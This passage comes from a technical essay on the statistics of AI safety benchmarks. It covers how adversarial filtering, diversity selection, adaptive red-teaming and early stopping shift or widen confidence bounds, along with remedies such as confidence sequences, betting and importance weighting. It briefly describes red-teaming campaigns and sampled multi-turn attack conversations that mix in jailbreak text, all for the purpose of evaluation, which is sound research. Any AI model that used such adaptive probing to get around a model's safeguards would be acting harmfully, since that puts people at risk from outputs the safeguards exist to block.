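In the example $w$ is 100, and the inequality gives exactly 10%. Another possibility is a limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any set of prompts. The two harm rates can't differ by more than this distance. In the example, the one kind of prompt alone makes the distance at least 9.9 points.

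Kaur also measured how far benchmarks are from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by a measure based on word frequencies and 0.19 by one based on a neural network's sentence representations. Their similarity to real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. Two measures of the distance between distributions put the benchmarks 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other.

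Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region. The distances don't fit this description well, because they put AdvBench about as far from HarmBench as from ordinary traffic. They also can't be converted into percentage points of harm. A distance between sentence representations limits the difference in harm rates only if similar sentences have similar harm probabilities, but a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

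The main limitation, which Kaur acknowledges, is that LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of ordinary queries. Builders of adversarial benchmarks want prompts that resemble deliberate misuse, so they may have intended a large distance from ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare the benchmarks with. The measurements therefore show that AdvBench and HarmBench don't represent ordinary users, which few people would dispute, but don't show whether they represent attackers.

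Even with a perfect sample of misuse, calculating a deployment rate also requires knowing what share of traffic is misuse. If misuse makes up 0.1% of traffic and a model answers 20% of it harmfully, misuse leads to harm in 0.02% of all conversations. The mix of misuse matters too. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, finds that weighting by real-world prevalence can separate models with similar scores by an order of magnitude. Suppose a benchmark has two equal categories. One model fails on 38% of the first and 2% of the second, and another model does the reverse. Both score 20%. If 95% of real misuse falls in the second category, their failure rates on real misuse are 3.8% and 36.2%.

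Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on shares of yes-or-no outcomes. They recommend calling such a share an empirical rate instead of a probability. This is sensible because "probability" suggests a population of prompts that most benchmark builders never defined.

### Keeping the prompts that one model failed

Adversarial filtering deliberately moves the centre of the bound. A builder runs a reference model on a pool of candidate prompts and keeps those on which it fails. Suppose the builder runs each prompt once, with fresh randomness in every run, and the model has a 10% chance of answering harmfully on each prompt in half the pool and a 50% chance on each prompt in the other half. Its harm rate on the pool is 30%.

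In the selecting run, the reference model fails on 100% of the kept prompts by construction. The harder prompts were five times as likely to pass the filter, so they make up five-sixths of the list. On a rerun, the expected score is

$$\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac56(0.5)\approx43.3\%.$$

For any pool in which the failure probability $p$ has mean $\bar p$ and variance $v$, the expected score on a rerun is

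$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\bar p+\frac{v}{\bar p}.$$

The fall from 100% to 43.3% is regression to the mean: the builder kept some prompts only because of one unlucky answer. The gap between 43.3% and 30% comes from the larger share of hard prompts among the kept prompts, and fresh answers can't remove it. The size of each part depends on how the model fails. If every prompt in the pool had a failure probability of 30%, the rerun would score 30%. If the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the rerun would score 100%.

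With a pool of about 1,730 independent prompts, the builder keeps roughly 520, and the half-width is still 6.0 points. The interval contains the pool rate of 30% in about one rerun in 3,000. With 100 kept prompts, the half-width would be 13.6 points, and the interval would contain 30% about half the time. So a larger benchmark makes the interval less likely to include the pool rate, although it gives a better estimate of the rate on prompts that pass the filter.

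Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin when extrapolating to deployment. But filtering can push the benchmark rate above the deployment rate. If deployment resembled the pool in the example, the benchmark rate would be 13 points too high, whereas in Kaur's argument it can be far too low. The direction of the error depends on how the builder chose the prompts, so a margin on one side isn't enough.

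Filtering also selects for scoring errors. Suppose 2% of the items in the pool have a faulty scoring rule that always counts the answer as harmful, and the model fails on 10% of the other items. The filter keeps all the faulty items and a tenth of the rest, so faulty items make up 17% of the finished list.

### Comparing other models on a filtered list

A filter built around one model might still be fair to others if it made the list harder for all of them equally. Let $q$ be another model's failure probability on a prompt, with mean $\bar q$ over the pool. On the filtered list its expected score is

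$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[pq]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\bar q+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar p}.$$

The penalty is proportional to the covariance between the failure probabilities of the evaluated model and the reference model. Consider three models that each fail on 30% of the pool. The first fails more often on the prompts that are hard for the reference model, and its expected score is 43.3%. The second fails 30% of the time on every prompt, so its expected score is 30%. The third fails half the time on the prompts that are easy for the reference model and 10% of the time on the others, and its expected score is 16.7%. The models are equally safe on the pool, but a filtered list of 520 prompts will almost certainly rank the first as the least safe and the third as the safest.

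When two models' failure probabilities vary equally across the pool, their covariance is largest if the probabilities match exactly. A filter should therefore be hardest on the reference model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four tests of language understanding against each of 18 models in turn and scored all 18 on every filtered version. A model scored on a test filtered against its own pretrained version generally fell several places in the ranking and never rose, though the weakest models had no room to fall.

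Rankings also changed with the choice of reference model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models answered 80% to 90% of the full set correctly. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%). Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter may favour some models over others, or that the ranking may have become mostly noise because the scores were so close together. If 18 models are spread over ten points, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart, and an error bar that small requires around 26,000 independent items. Noise can't explain why models did worst on tests filtered against themselves, so both effects probably contributed.

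Filtering against stronger models also left more items on which the human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several reference models might spread the penalty more fairly but wouldn't solve this problem, because it appeared with every reference model.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of items that people wrote while watching a model's answers. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. Few datasets are built this way, so the researchers didn't draw strong conclusions about the method. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and their tests measured correctness, so it is uncertain how large the distortion would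 be in a current safety benchmark. It depends on how closely models' failures agree, which an evaluator could check by computing the covariance on an unfiltered pool.

### Selections that keep the width

If the pool consists of independent draws, filtering it item by item does not change the width of the bound, because such filtering fits the exception Combes makes for conditions on each variable separately. The number of items kept, $n$, is random, but the bound holds for whatever value it takes.

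The filter Phang and colleagues used in their experiments meets this condition. It uses simple classifiers to predict the answers and removes items they get right more often than a set threshold. An earlier version trained the classifiers on the same items it was filtering and limited the number removed in each round, so whether one item stayed could depend on the others. Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers on separate data and removed every item above the threshold, so once the classifiers are fixed, whether an item stays depends only on that item.

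Filtering items one at a time doesn't remove dependence that was already in the candidate pool. If 520 candidates form 52 families of ten with fully shared results, and the model fails on 30% of the families, about 16 families pass the filter. The list then has about 160 prompts, but the bound's half-width is 34 points because only the 16 families count as independent draws.

Builders often fix the length of the list instead, for example by keeping the 520 hardest of 2,080 candidates according to a difficulty score. The kept prompts are dependent, because each one takes a place from another. But given the cut-off (the difficulty score of the hardest rejected candidate), they are independent draws from the prompts above it, provided they are in random order and there are no ties. With 95% probability, the benchmark score on these prompts lies within 6.0 points of the harm rate among prompts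 above that cut-off.

All 520 items share the same cut-off, which would be slightly different with another pool. With 2,080 candidates, the cut-off's position in the population has a standard deviation of about one percentile. If the harm rate is 30% at the cut-off and averages 50% above it, a shift of one standard deviation moves the expected score by about 0.8 points. Including a shared-factor term of that size in the bound raises the half-width only to about 6.3 points.

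The evaluator can avoid this approximation by treating the selection as part of the scoring formula, which makes the 2,080 candidates the independent inputs. Replacing one candidate changes at most one place on the list, so it moves the score by at most $1/520$. The squared constants sum to $2080/520^2$, and the half-width is 11.9 points. The same argument works for other ways of selecting from an independent pool, as long as replacing one candidate changes only a few places. It can fail if the builder picks each prompt to differ from those already chosen, because a different first pick may change the whole list.

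### Choosing for diversity

A builder can also select for diversity at random, with a procedure that rarely chooses similar prompts together. In determinantal sampling, a matrix $K$ holds each prompt's probability of being chosen on its diagonal and a measure of similarity between pairs elsewhere. The probability of choosing both prompt $i$ and prompt $j$ is

$$K_{ii}K_{jj}-|K_{ij}|^2,$$

which is lower than for independent choices unless the two are completely dissimilar. This is negative dependence: choosing one prompt makes similar ones less likely.

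Hoeffding's inequality survives many forms of negative dependence. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the builder chooses prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise. A weak condition, negative cylinder dependence, requires that for every set $S$ of prompts

$$\mathbb{P}(X_i=1\text{ for all }i\in S)\le\prod_{i\in S}\mathbb{P}(X_i=1),$$

and likewise with 0 in place of 1. As Pemantle and Peres (2011) explain in *Concentration of Lipschitz functionals of determinantal and other strong Rayleigh measures*, the proof expands $\mathbb{E}[e^{s\sum X_i}]$ into expectations of products. Each is at most the product of the expectations, which is its value under independence, so the usual bound follows. A stronger condition, negative association, requires that any two increasing functions of separate groups of the $X_i$ have a covariance of zero or less. It implies negative cylinder dependence, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for the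 number of chosen items under this condition too.

For general scores, Pemantle and Peres use a still stronger condition. A selection is strongly Rayleigh if the polynomial $\mathbb{E}[\prod_i z_i^{X_i}]$ is never zero when all the $z_i$ are complex numbers with positive imaginary parts. Determinantal sampling satisfies this, and so does drawing a simple random subset. If the builder always chooses $k$ prompts, and adding or removing one changes a function $f$ by at most 1, then

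$$\mathbb{P}(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge a)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2}{8k}\right).$$

The proof reveals the chosen prompts one at a time. Each step fixes one prompt and displaces at most one other, so the forecast of $f$ moves by at most 2 in either direction. That is an interval of length 4, compared with length 1 in McDiarmid's proof. The half-width for the harm rate on 520 chosen prompts is therefore four times as large, at 23.8 points.

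The plain share of harmful answers has a much tighter bound. Pemantle and Peres show that under a strongly Rayleigh selection, the number of chosen items is distributed like a sum of independent yes-or-no variables. The same is true of the number chosen from any subset of the pool, such as the prompts that the model fails. The count of failures among 520 chosen prompts therefore behaves like a sum of at most 520 independent variables, and the half-width is again 6.0 points.

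Scores that subtract one group of items from another lose this advantage. If a model fails on exactly one prompt in each of 260 pairs, and a fair coin decides which, its overall score is always 50% and has no error. But the gap in failure rate between the first and second members of the pairs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 if all 520 results were independent. Pemantle and Peres use this construction to show that McDiarmid's inequality can't hold unchanged under negative association. Whether it holds with a worse constant was an open question when they wrote.

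Garbe and Vondrák (2018), in *Concentration of Lipschitz Functions of Negatively Dependent Variables*, proved a McDiarmid-type bound under another condition, negative regression, which requires that raising the values of some variables never raises the expected value of an increasing function of the others. According to *Concentration of Submodular Functions and Read-k Families Under Negative Dependence* (2023), negative association doesn't imply negative regression, and nobody knows whether the reverse holds.

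Small changes to a selection rule can take it outside these theorems. Independent yes-or-no results are strongly Rayleigh when conditioned on an exact total, as when a builder keeps a list only if the reference model fails on exactly half of it. If the builder accepts any total between 250 and 270, the theorem no longer applies, because conditioning on a range of more than two totals can destroy the property, as Pemantle and Peres note. A person who picks varied prompts by eye is further outside the theory, since no one can write down the probabilities of their choices.

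Selecting items for diversity also shifts the bound's centre, even when it leaves its width unchanged. Suppose 90% of the pool consists of similar prompts with a harm rate of 10%, and the rest are unusual prompts with a rate of 50%. The pool rate is 14%. If selecting for diversity makes each kind half of the benchmark, the expected score is 30%.

### Hard lists and known selection probabilities

One reply is that a hard list is for finding failures, not for estimating a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an existence proof, since one harmful answer shows that the model can produce it, wherever the prompt came from. Filtering also makes the search for failures more efficient. Suppose the model fails half the time on 1% of the prompts in a pool, and once in a thousand attempts on the rest. The harm rate on the whole pool is about 0.6%, but on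 prompts that the model failed on a first attempt, the rate on a second attempt is about 42%. A developer looking for failures to fix would find about 70 times as many per attempt with the filtered list.

This defence is sound, but it doesn't justify the way evaluators usually use the scores. A percentage from such a list depends on the builder's selection as well as on the model, so the 42% doesn't support a statement about risk. It does estimate the rate on that fixed list, which can be enough for tracking one model over time. Kaur adds that a high success rate isn't a good measure of how well a test identifies unsafe models. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign shifts the odds towards acceptable by a factor of 9. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, five independent failed campaigns shift the odds by a factor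 of only 7.6. A list on which every model fails is also poor at distinguishing unsafe models from acceptable ones.

A second reply is that the builder can undo the selection by weighting, provided the selection probabilities are known. Take the pool with failure probabilities of 10% and 50% again, and suppose 520 of 1,733 prompts fail in the selecting run. This time the builder keeps all 520 failures and a random tenth of the other 1,213 prompts, about 121. On a rerun, the reference model's expected harm rate is 43.3% in the first group and 24.3% in the second. Weighting the groups by their shares of the pool gives

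$$0.3\times43.3\%+0.7\times24.3\%=30\%,$$

which is the pool rate. Each of the 121 prompts now counts for about ten, so the half-width is 8.8 points, compared with 5.4 for 641 prompts drawn from the pool at random. In exchange, the builder gets a benchmark that contains every prompt that failed and still yields an estimate for the whole pool. The same weights work for any other model, and a similar method works in sequential tests if the procedure records each selection probability as it goes.

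Weighting requires that every prompt in the target population had some chance of selection. The usual filter excludes all 1,213 prompts that passed, so the finished list can't show how often the model would fail on them later. Weighting also recovers only the rate on the pool. To estimate a deployment rate, the evaluator would need to know how common each kind of prompt is in real use, and nobody outside the companies that receive attacks seems to have such data for them. Most hand-written benchmarks have no recorded pool. Their writers kept the prompts they thought would work and rejected others before typing them, so there are no selection probabilities from which to calculate weights.

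## Designing the test so that adaptive choices keep a valid bound

A tester who picks every prompt by a written rule, using random numbers that the software records, knows the selection probabilities. The rule may use the model's earlier answers. Red-teamers already follow up on whatever looks promising, and a test that forbids this will miss failures that a real attacker would find. The bound does not require forbidding it. In McDiarmid's inequality, the changes in the forecast have mean zero however the items depend on each other. The proof uses independence only to limit their size, so the bound still holds if the tester can limit it in another way.

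### A score built one item at a time

Let $\mathcal F_{i-1}$ stand for everything settled before the model answers prompt $i$: the earlier prompts, answers and rulings, and the choice of prompt $i$ itself. Let $X_i$ be the result, between 0 and 1, and let

$$p_i=\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]$$

be the conditional failure rate, the probability of a harmful answer to this prompt at this point in the test. The difference $D_i=X_i-p_i$ has mean zero given the past and lies between $-p_i$ and $1-p_i$, an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma therefore gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{sD_i}\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\le e^{s^2/8}$ at every step. Multiplying these limits from the last item back to the first and applying Markov's inequality, as before, yields the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for an average:

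$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\Big|\frac1n\sum_i X_i-\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big|\ge t\Big)\le2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 520 prompts the half-width is 6.0 points, the same as under independence. But the bound is now centred on the average conditional failure rate of the items the tester chose. This target is random because it depends on the path the test took. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes such a running average of conditional means as a moving parameter.

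Suppose two testers each put 520 prompts to the same model. One stays with topics where the model fails 2% of the time. The other does the same for 260 prompts, then finds a topic where the model fails 40% of the time and spends the remaining 260 on it. Their expected scores are 2% and 21%. If their observed scores match these, their intervals run from 0% to 8% and from 15% to 27%. The intervals don't overlap, yet both are valid, because the first tester's target is 2% and the second's is 21%. Anyone who thinks the two scores estimate the same property of the model will conclude that at least one tester made a mistake.

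The inequality holds even when its target is uninformative. In the example of 520 copies of one prompt that share a single result, harmful with probability 30%, every $p_i$ after the first answer is either 0 or 1. The average conditional rate is therefore always within 0.14 percentage points of the score, so the bound effectively compares the score with itself. The target becomes informative if every prompt gets a fresh conversation and its own random numbers, as on a fixed list. Then $p_i$ is the failure probability of prompt $i$, which anyone can estimate by running that prompt again.

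The tester must also count every prompt. This inequality doesn't cover a score over only the 260 productive prompts, because the tester chose those after seeing the answers.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that no statistical framework had formalized what the target of inference can be when testers adapt freely and nobody knows their sampling scheme. The path average is one possible target, but it describes only the prompts that a particular tester happened to reach.

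### When one answer redirects the test

An evaluator might prefer to centre the bound on the expected score across all the paths the test could have taken. Each item's constant must then include its effects on all later items. Suppose the second tester moves to the productive topic only if answer 260 is harmful. That answer contributes 0.19 points directly but moves the forecast of the final score by 19 points through the later prompts. If any answer could redirect the whole remaining test, the constant for item $i$ is $(n-i+1)/n$, and the half-width for 520 prompts is about 1,790 points.

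With a plain average, the evaluator can handle adaptive choices by accepting the path-dependent target, because each result enters the score separately and can be compared with its own conditional rate $p_i$. A worst-category score can't be separated this way, because one changed answer can send the tester to another category for the rest of the test, changing both the results and the number of items behind each category average. The evaluator can instead bound each category average separately, around the conditional rates in that category. The tester's choices determine how many items each category gets, so each bound must hold at whatever size the category reaches.

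### Stopping when a failure turns up

The same need arises when the tester decides during the test when to stop. If a model fails on 10% of prompts and the tester stops at the first harmful answer, the score is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of prompts asked. Its expected value is

$$\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}\approx25.6\%$$

for $p=0.1$, mainly because a tester who succeeds on the first or second prompt records 100% or 50%. Less deliberate stopping is common too. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of how vision-language models read price charts, notes that evaluators routinely cut runs short because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model.

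The usual interval has a 95% chance of covering the target at one sample size fixed in advance, but a lower chance of covering it at all sizes at once. If testing can continue indefinitely at a constant failure rate other than 0% or 100%, the interval is certain to exclude the true rate at some point, and a tester who checks after every answer can stop there.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all valid at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none of them ever misses its target, so the tester may stop at any time and for any reason. The construction of Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, extends the exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality from one sample size to all of them. For a fixed $s>0$, consider

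$$M_k=\exp\Big(s\sum_{i\le k}D_i-\frac{ks^2}{8}\Big).$$

This process starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value no higher than its present one. Ville's inequality, which is Markov's inequality for a whole path, states that such a process ever reaches $1/a$ with probability at most $a$. Taking $a=\delta/2$ in each direction, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Big|\frac1k\sum_{i\le k}D_i\Big|<\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{sk}+\frac s8\quad\text{for every }k.$$

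The tester can choose $s$ to suit a planned size. For 520 prompts the best value is about 0.24, which gives the same half-width at 520 as a fixed-size test, 6.0 points. The half-width is larger than that of a fixed-size test only if the tester stops at a different size. With a single $s$ the half-width never falls below $s/8$, here 3.0 points, however long the test runs. Averaging $M_k$ over many values of $s$ removes this limit, and Ville's inequality still applies to the average. Howard and colleagues develop sequences whose widths shrink to zero. The last column of the table averages over normally distributed $s$ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. All half-widths are in percentage points at 95% confidence.

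| Items when testing stops | Size fixed in advance | Any stopping time, $s=0.24$ | Any stopping time, averaged over $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 18.5 | 16.9 |
| 260 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| 520 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 2,080 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The same method works when category sizes depend on the answers. If the evaluator gives each of ten categories a tenth of the error probability and tunes $s$ to 52 items, any category that ends up with 52 items has a half-width of 24 points, the same as if the sizes had been fixed beforehand.

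### Betting against a failure rate

These intervals are still wide when failures are rare, because they allow for the largest possible variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build narrower ones from imaginary bets. To test whether the failure rate is $m$, a gambler starts with one unit and bets that answers will be harmless. In a simple version of the game, each harmless answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1/(1-m/2)$ and each harmful answer by half as much. If the rate is $m$, the expected factor is

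$$\frac{(1-m)+m/2}{1-m/2}=1,$$

so the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40 units. The evaluator rejects every $m$ at which the gambler gets there. A second gambler, who bets on harmful answers, supplies the lower limit with the other 2.5%.

If the first tester sees 10 harmful answers in 520, a score of 1.9%, this bet gives an upper limit of 4.0%, compared with 7.9% from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The betting limit is valid even if the tester could have stopped at any point. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) shows that Hoeffding's interval is a special case of betting, so a better betting strategy can only tighten it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend the method to sampling without replacement, which would let an evaluator work through a fixed list in random order and stop once the answer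 is clear.

The simple bet above never changes, and its 4.0% limit also holds for the average conditional rate when the failure rate changes during the test, because for a given average the product of the terms $1-p_i/2$ is largest when all the rates are equal. Most betting strategies adjust their stakes as results arrive. This makes them efficient for a constant rate, but their bounds can miss the average of a changing one. A gambler who bets during the second tester's first 260 prompts and stops when the productive topic appears would easily reject a failure rate of 15%, although the average over the test was 21%. The rejection is correct, but it shows only that the rate was below 15% on at least one item.

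The evaluator must also bet on the right unit. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, items within each market episode are dependent, so the valid tests place one bet per episode. The paper treats bets on individual items as descriptive and warns that shuffling the items doesn't remove the dependence. If a safety benchmark targets a wider population, the corresponding unit is the item family.

### Weights that restore a fixed target

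A tester can keep choosing adaptively and still estimate the failure rate on a fixed pool, by weighting each result according to how likely its selection was. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed this for cases where running the model is cheap but obtaining correct labels is expensive. The tester has a pool of $N$ items and can afford to judge $M$ of them. At step $m$ the tester draws an unjudged item, giving item $i$ probability $q_m(i)$, which may depend on everything seen so far. Let $i_m$ be the item drawn at that step, and let $r_m$ be its probability under a uniform draw, $1/(N-m+1)$, divided by its actual probability $q_m(i_m)$. The estimate is

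$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M v_mX_{i_m},\qquad v_m=\frac{(M-m)+(N-M)\,r_m}{N-m}.$$

If every draw is uniform, each $r_m$ is 1 and so is every weight. An item gets a lower weight if the tester was more likely to draw it than under uniform sampling, and a higher weight if less likely. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced these weights and proves that the estimate is unbiased. The weights are also all 1 if the tester judges the whole pool.

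Suppose the second tester's productive topic makes up a tenth of a very large pool. The failure rate is 40% on that topic and 2% elsewhere, so it is 5.8% on the pool. For each prompt, a fair coin decides whether the tester draws from the topic or from the rest. The unweighted score is again 21% on average. The weights are 0.2 for the topic and 1.8 for the rest, and

$$0.5\times0.2\times40\%+0.5\times1.8\times2\%=5.8\%.$$

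A result outside the topic can now move the score by $1.8/520$, which raises the guaranteed half-width from 6.0 to 10.7 points. In general, if every remaining item always has at least $1/w$ of its probability under a uniform draw, the half-width is at most about $w$ times that for a random subset.

The typical error moves the other way. The normal approximation gives a half-width of 1.7 points with the coin flips and 2.0 with uniform draws, because the coin flips let the tester use more prompts where results vary. Kossen and colleagues point out that drawing items in proportion to their true loss would give the exact pool average from a single item. Those losses aren't known beforehand, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a second model. Bad predictions don't bias the estimate as long as every remaining item has some chance of selection, but they can make it erratic. *Active Surrogate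 Estimators* (2022) warns that poorly calibrated weights from early steps stay in the estimate and can greatly increase its variance. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same weights for language models.

If the tester abandons the rest of the pool after finding a productive topic, weighting can't recover the pool rate from the later prompts, just as it can't with a filtered list. Mixing in occasional uniform draws prevents this and limits the weights. If at least half the draws are uniform, no weight exceeds 2.

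### One campaign, one trial

Kaur's rule that an adaptive campaign is a single trial is compatible with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which counts all 520 of the second tester's prompts. The inequality applies to the prompts that the tester reached, whereas Kaur's rule concerns how such campaigns usually turn out. If the second tester had found the productive topic after 100 prompts, the expected score would have been 32.7%, compared with 9.3% after 420 prompts. One campaign can't show how much the time of discovery varies. For the average score over campaigns, ten independent repetitions give a half-width of 42.9 points, no matter how many prompts each contains.

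Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the analysis in the evaluator's favour is to count each probe as a trial, which multiplies the sample size by the number of probes in a campaign. Kaur also requires a second trial to start fresh, which rules out carrying over knowledge from the first trial as well as conversation history. A tester who remembers the productive topic would begin the next campaign at a 40% failure rate, and so would a new tester who reads the old one's notes or an automated attacker that keeps its library of successful prompts. If the same few operators run many campaigns, each operator's campaigns form one family, and the number of operators determines the half-width.

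Campaigns can be worth the resources they require. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that result is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark that distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But the evaluator has to know the campaign's success rates. Kaur recommends measuring how often the procedure finds a dangerous capability in a positive control, a reference model known to have it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

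### Drawing whole conversations from a stated distribution

Automation makes it feasible to repeat campaigns many times. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, a method that treats a multi-turn conversation as one random draw. For each of 68 scenarios in the main evaluation, the researchers prepared 100 prompts and defined four probability distributions over sequences of them. Under one distribution, a stated random rule picks the next prompt based on whether the model refused the last one. The researchers drew 50 independent conversations from each distribution, counted a conversation as a failure if a judge model flagged any answer, and calculated an exact 95% interval for the failure probability.

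The adaptive choices don't affect this interval because each one happens within a single draw. The number of possible conversations doesn't affect it either. A hundred prompts allow about nine billion five-turn conversations with no repeated prompts, but 50 draws are as informative about a space of that size as about a small one. With no failures in 50 draws, the exact upper limit is 7.1%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 19.2%.

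The target is the failure probability under a distribution the evaluators invented, and that probability can change greatly with the distribution. For one model on chemical and biological scenarios, the median limits were 55% and 82% when conversations combined random prompts with occasional jailbreak text, and 21% and 49% under the adaptive rule. Like the two testers' intervals, these don't conflict, but it is hard to say which interval describes the model's risk because nobody knows which distribution real attackers resemble.

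The summary figures also lack the individual intervals' guarantee. Four distributions for each of 68 scenarios give 272 intervals per model, and on average up to about 14 of them would miss the true failure rate. The median lower limit and the median upper limit over many scenarios don't form a 95% interval for any one failure rate. An evaluator who wants a single figure could draw a scenario at random for each conversation and calculate one interval from all the draws.

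*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar design to a far narrower target, the probability that a model gives an invalid answer to one particular question. It asks the model that question repeatedly and bounds this probability, with guarantees that still hold if sampling stops early.

### An attacker who watches the sampling

In these designs the evaluator writes the prompts or the rule that picks them, but in a public red-teaming contest the attackers write the prompts, and the organizers may have time to judge only a random sample of them. If attackers can see which submissions were judged, they can use that information to write their next ones.

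Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study this as a game. In every round an adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the decision. The sample should be representative of the whole stream. Reservoir sampling keeps the first $k$ items, then admits each later item $i$ with probability $k/i$, replacing a random item in the sample.

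For one property fixed in advance, such as whether the judges would rule an answer harmful, the adversary gains little. The sampler's random choice comes after the adversary has committed to the item, so the adversary can't steer harmful items away from the sample. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use a martingale to prove that the share in the sample lies within $\varepsilon$ of the share in the stream with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

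$$k\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 520 judged submissions, $\varepsilon$ is 11.9 points, however many submissions arrive and however the attackers react.

Matching many properties at once is harder. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary submits 0.5, then moves to the middle of the upper half if the sampler keeps it and to the middle of the lower half otherwise, and repeats this within each remaining interval. If the sampler keeps each item with a fixed probability, every number in the sample is then smaller than every number outside it, so the sample's median is badly wrong. The attack requires extremely precise numbers, with up to $2^{520}$ possible values for 520 submissions, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard it as theoretical. Adding the logarithm of the number of properties to $\ln(2/\delta)$ makes the bound hold for all of them at once against any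 adversary. For 1,000 harm categories and 520 judged submissions, all the shares are accurate to within 20.2 points.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) found exactly which collections of properties allow accurate sampling against an adaptive adversary in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*. When items are independent draws, the required sample size depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the properties can divide in every possible way. Against an adaptive adversary, it depends on the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of items the adversary can choose in succession, each based on the labels so far, such that every sequence of yes-or-no labels fits some property. For cut-offs on a scale of 1,024 values, the VC dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is 10. A sample size of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$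 is enough for Littlestone dimension $d$.

The theory compares the sample with the stream, so its target is again path-dependent. A contest that attracts skilled attackers will produce a high harm rate. Judging a random sample of their attempts will estimate that rate accurately, but it won't show how the model behaves with other users.

### Benchmarks written in rounds

Some benchmarks adapt to successive models. *Dynabench* (2021), a web platform for language tasks, collects items over several rounds from people who try to fool the best current models. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes an idealized version. In each round, developers fit a classifier with error at most $\epsilon$ on the current mixture of items. Annotators then find the classifier's errors on the underlying distribution and add them to the mixture for the next round.

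Three rounds are enough for a large improvement. If the benchmark starts from the underlying distribution and mixes its parts equally, the second classifier can fail on at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the first one's errors, because those errors make up half of its mixture. The third can fail on at most $3\epsilon$ of the errors of either predecessor. A majority vote of the three fails only where at least two of them do, which is at most $11\epsilon^2$ of the distribution, or 0.11% for $\epsilon=1\%$. Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds may bring no improvement beyond order $\epsilon^2$, because the growing mixture gives too little weight to what earlier classifiers had learned. A more complicated design, built from whole sequences of rounds, reaches order $\epsilon^3$.

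Scores from different rounds are therefore poor evidence of progress. Each new classifier could have 1% error on its own round's mixture while the majority vote's error on the original distribution falls to a ninth of that. Wrong labels distort the rounds further. Shirali and colleagues show that they make the benchmark concentrate on mislabelled items. If 1% of labels are wrong and a model makes real errors on another 1% of items, half of the apparent errors annotators find are mislabelled items. Once real errors fall to 0.1%, mislabelled items make up 91% of what annotators find.

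Their theory works with whole distributions and ignores the error from finite samples, so it gives no half-width. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can give one if each round's model gives fresh answers to the finished prompts, but the bound then applies to an average over several models. Suppose a safety benchmark has four rounds of 130 prompts, and successive models fail on 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the prompts in their rounds. The pooled score lies within 6.0 points of 18.75% with 95% probability, but none of the four models has that failure rate. Only the last 130 results come from the newest model, and their half-width is 11.9 points.

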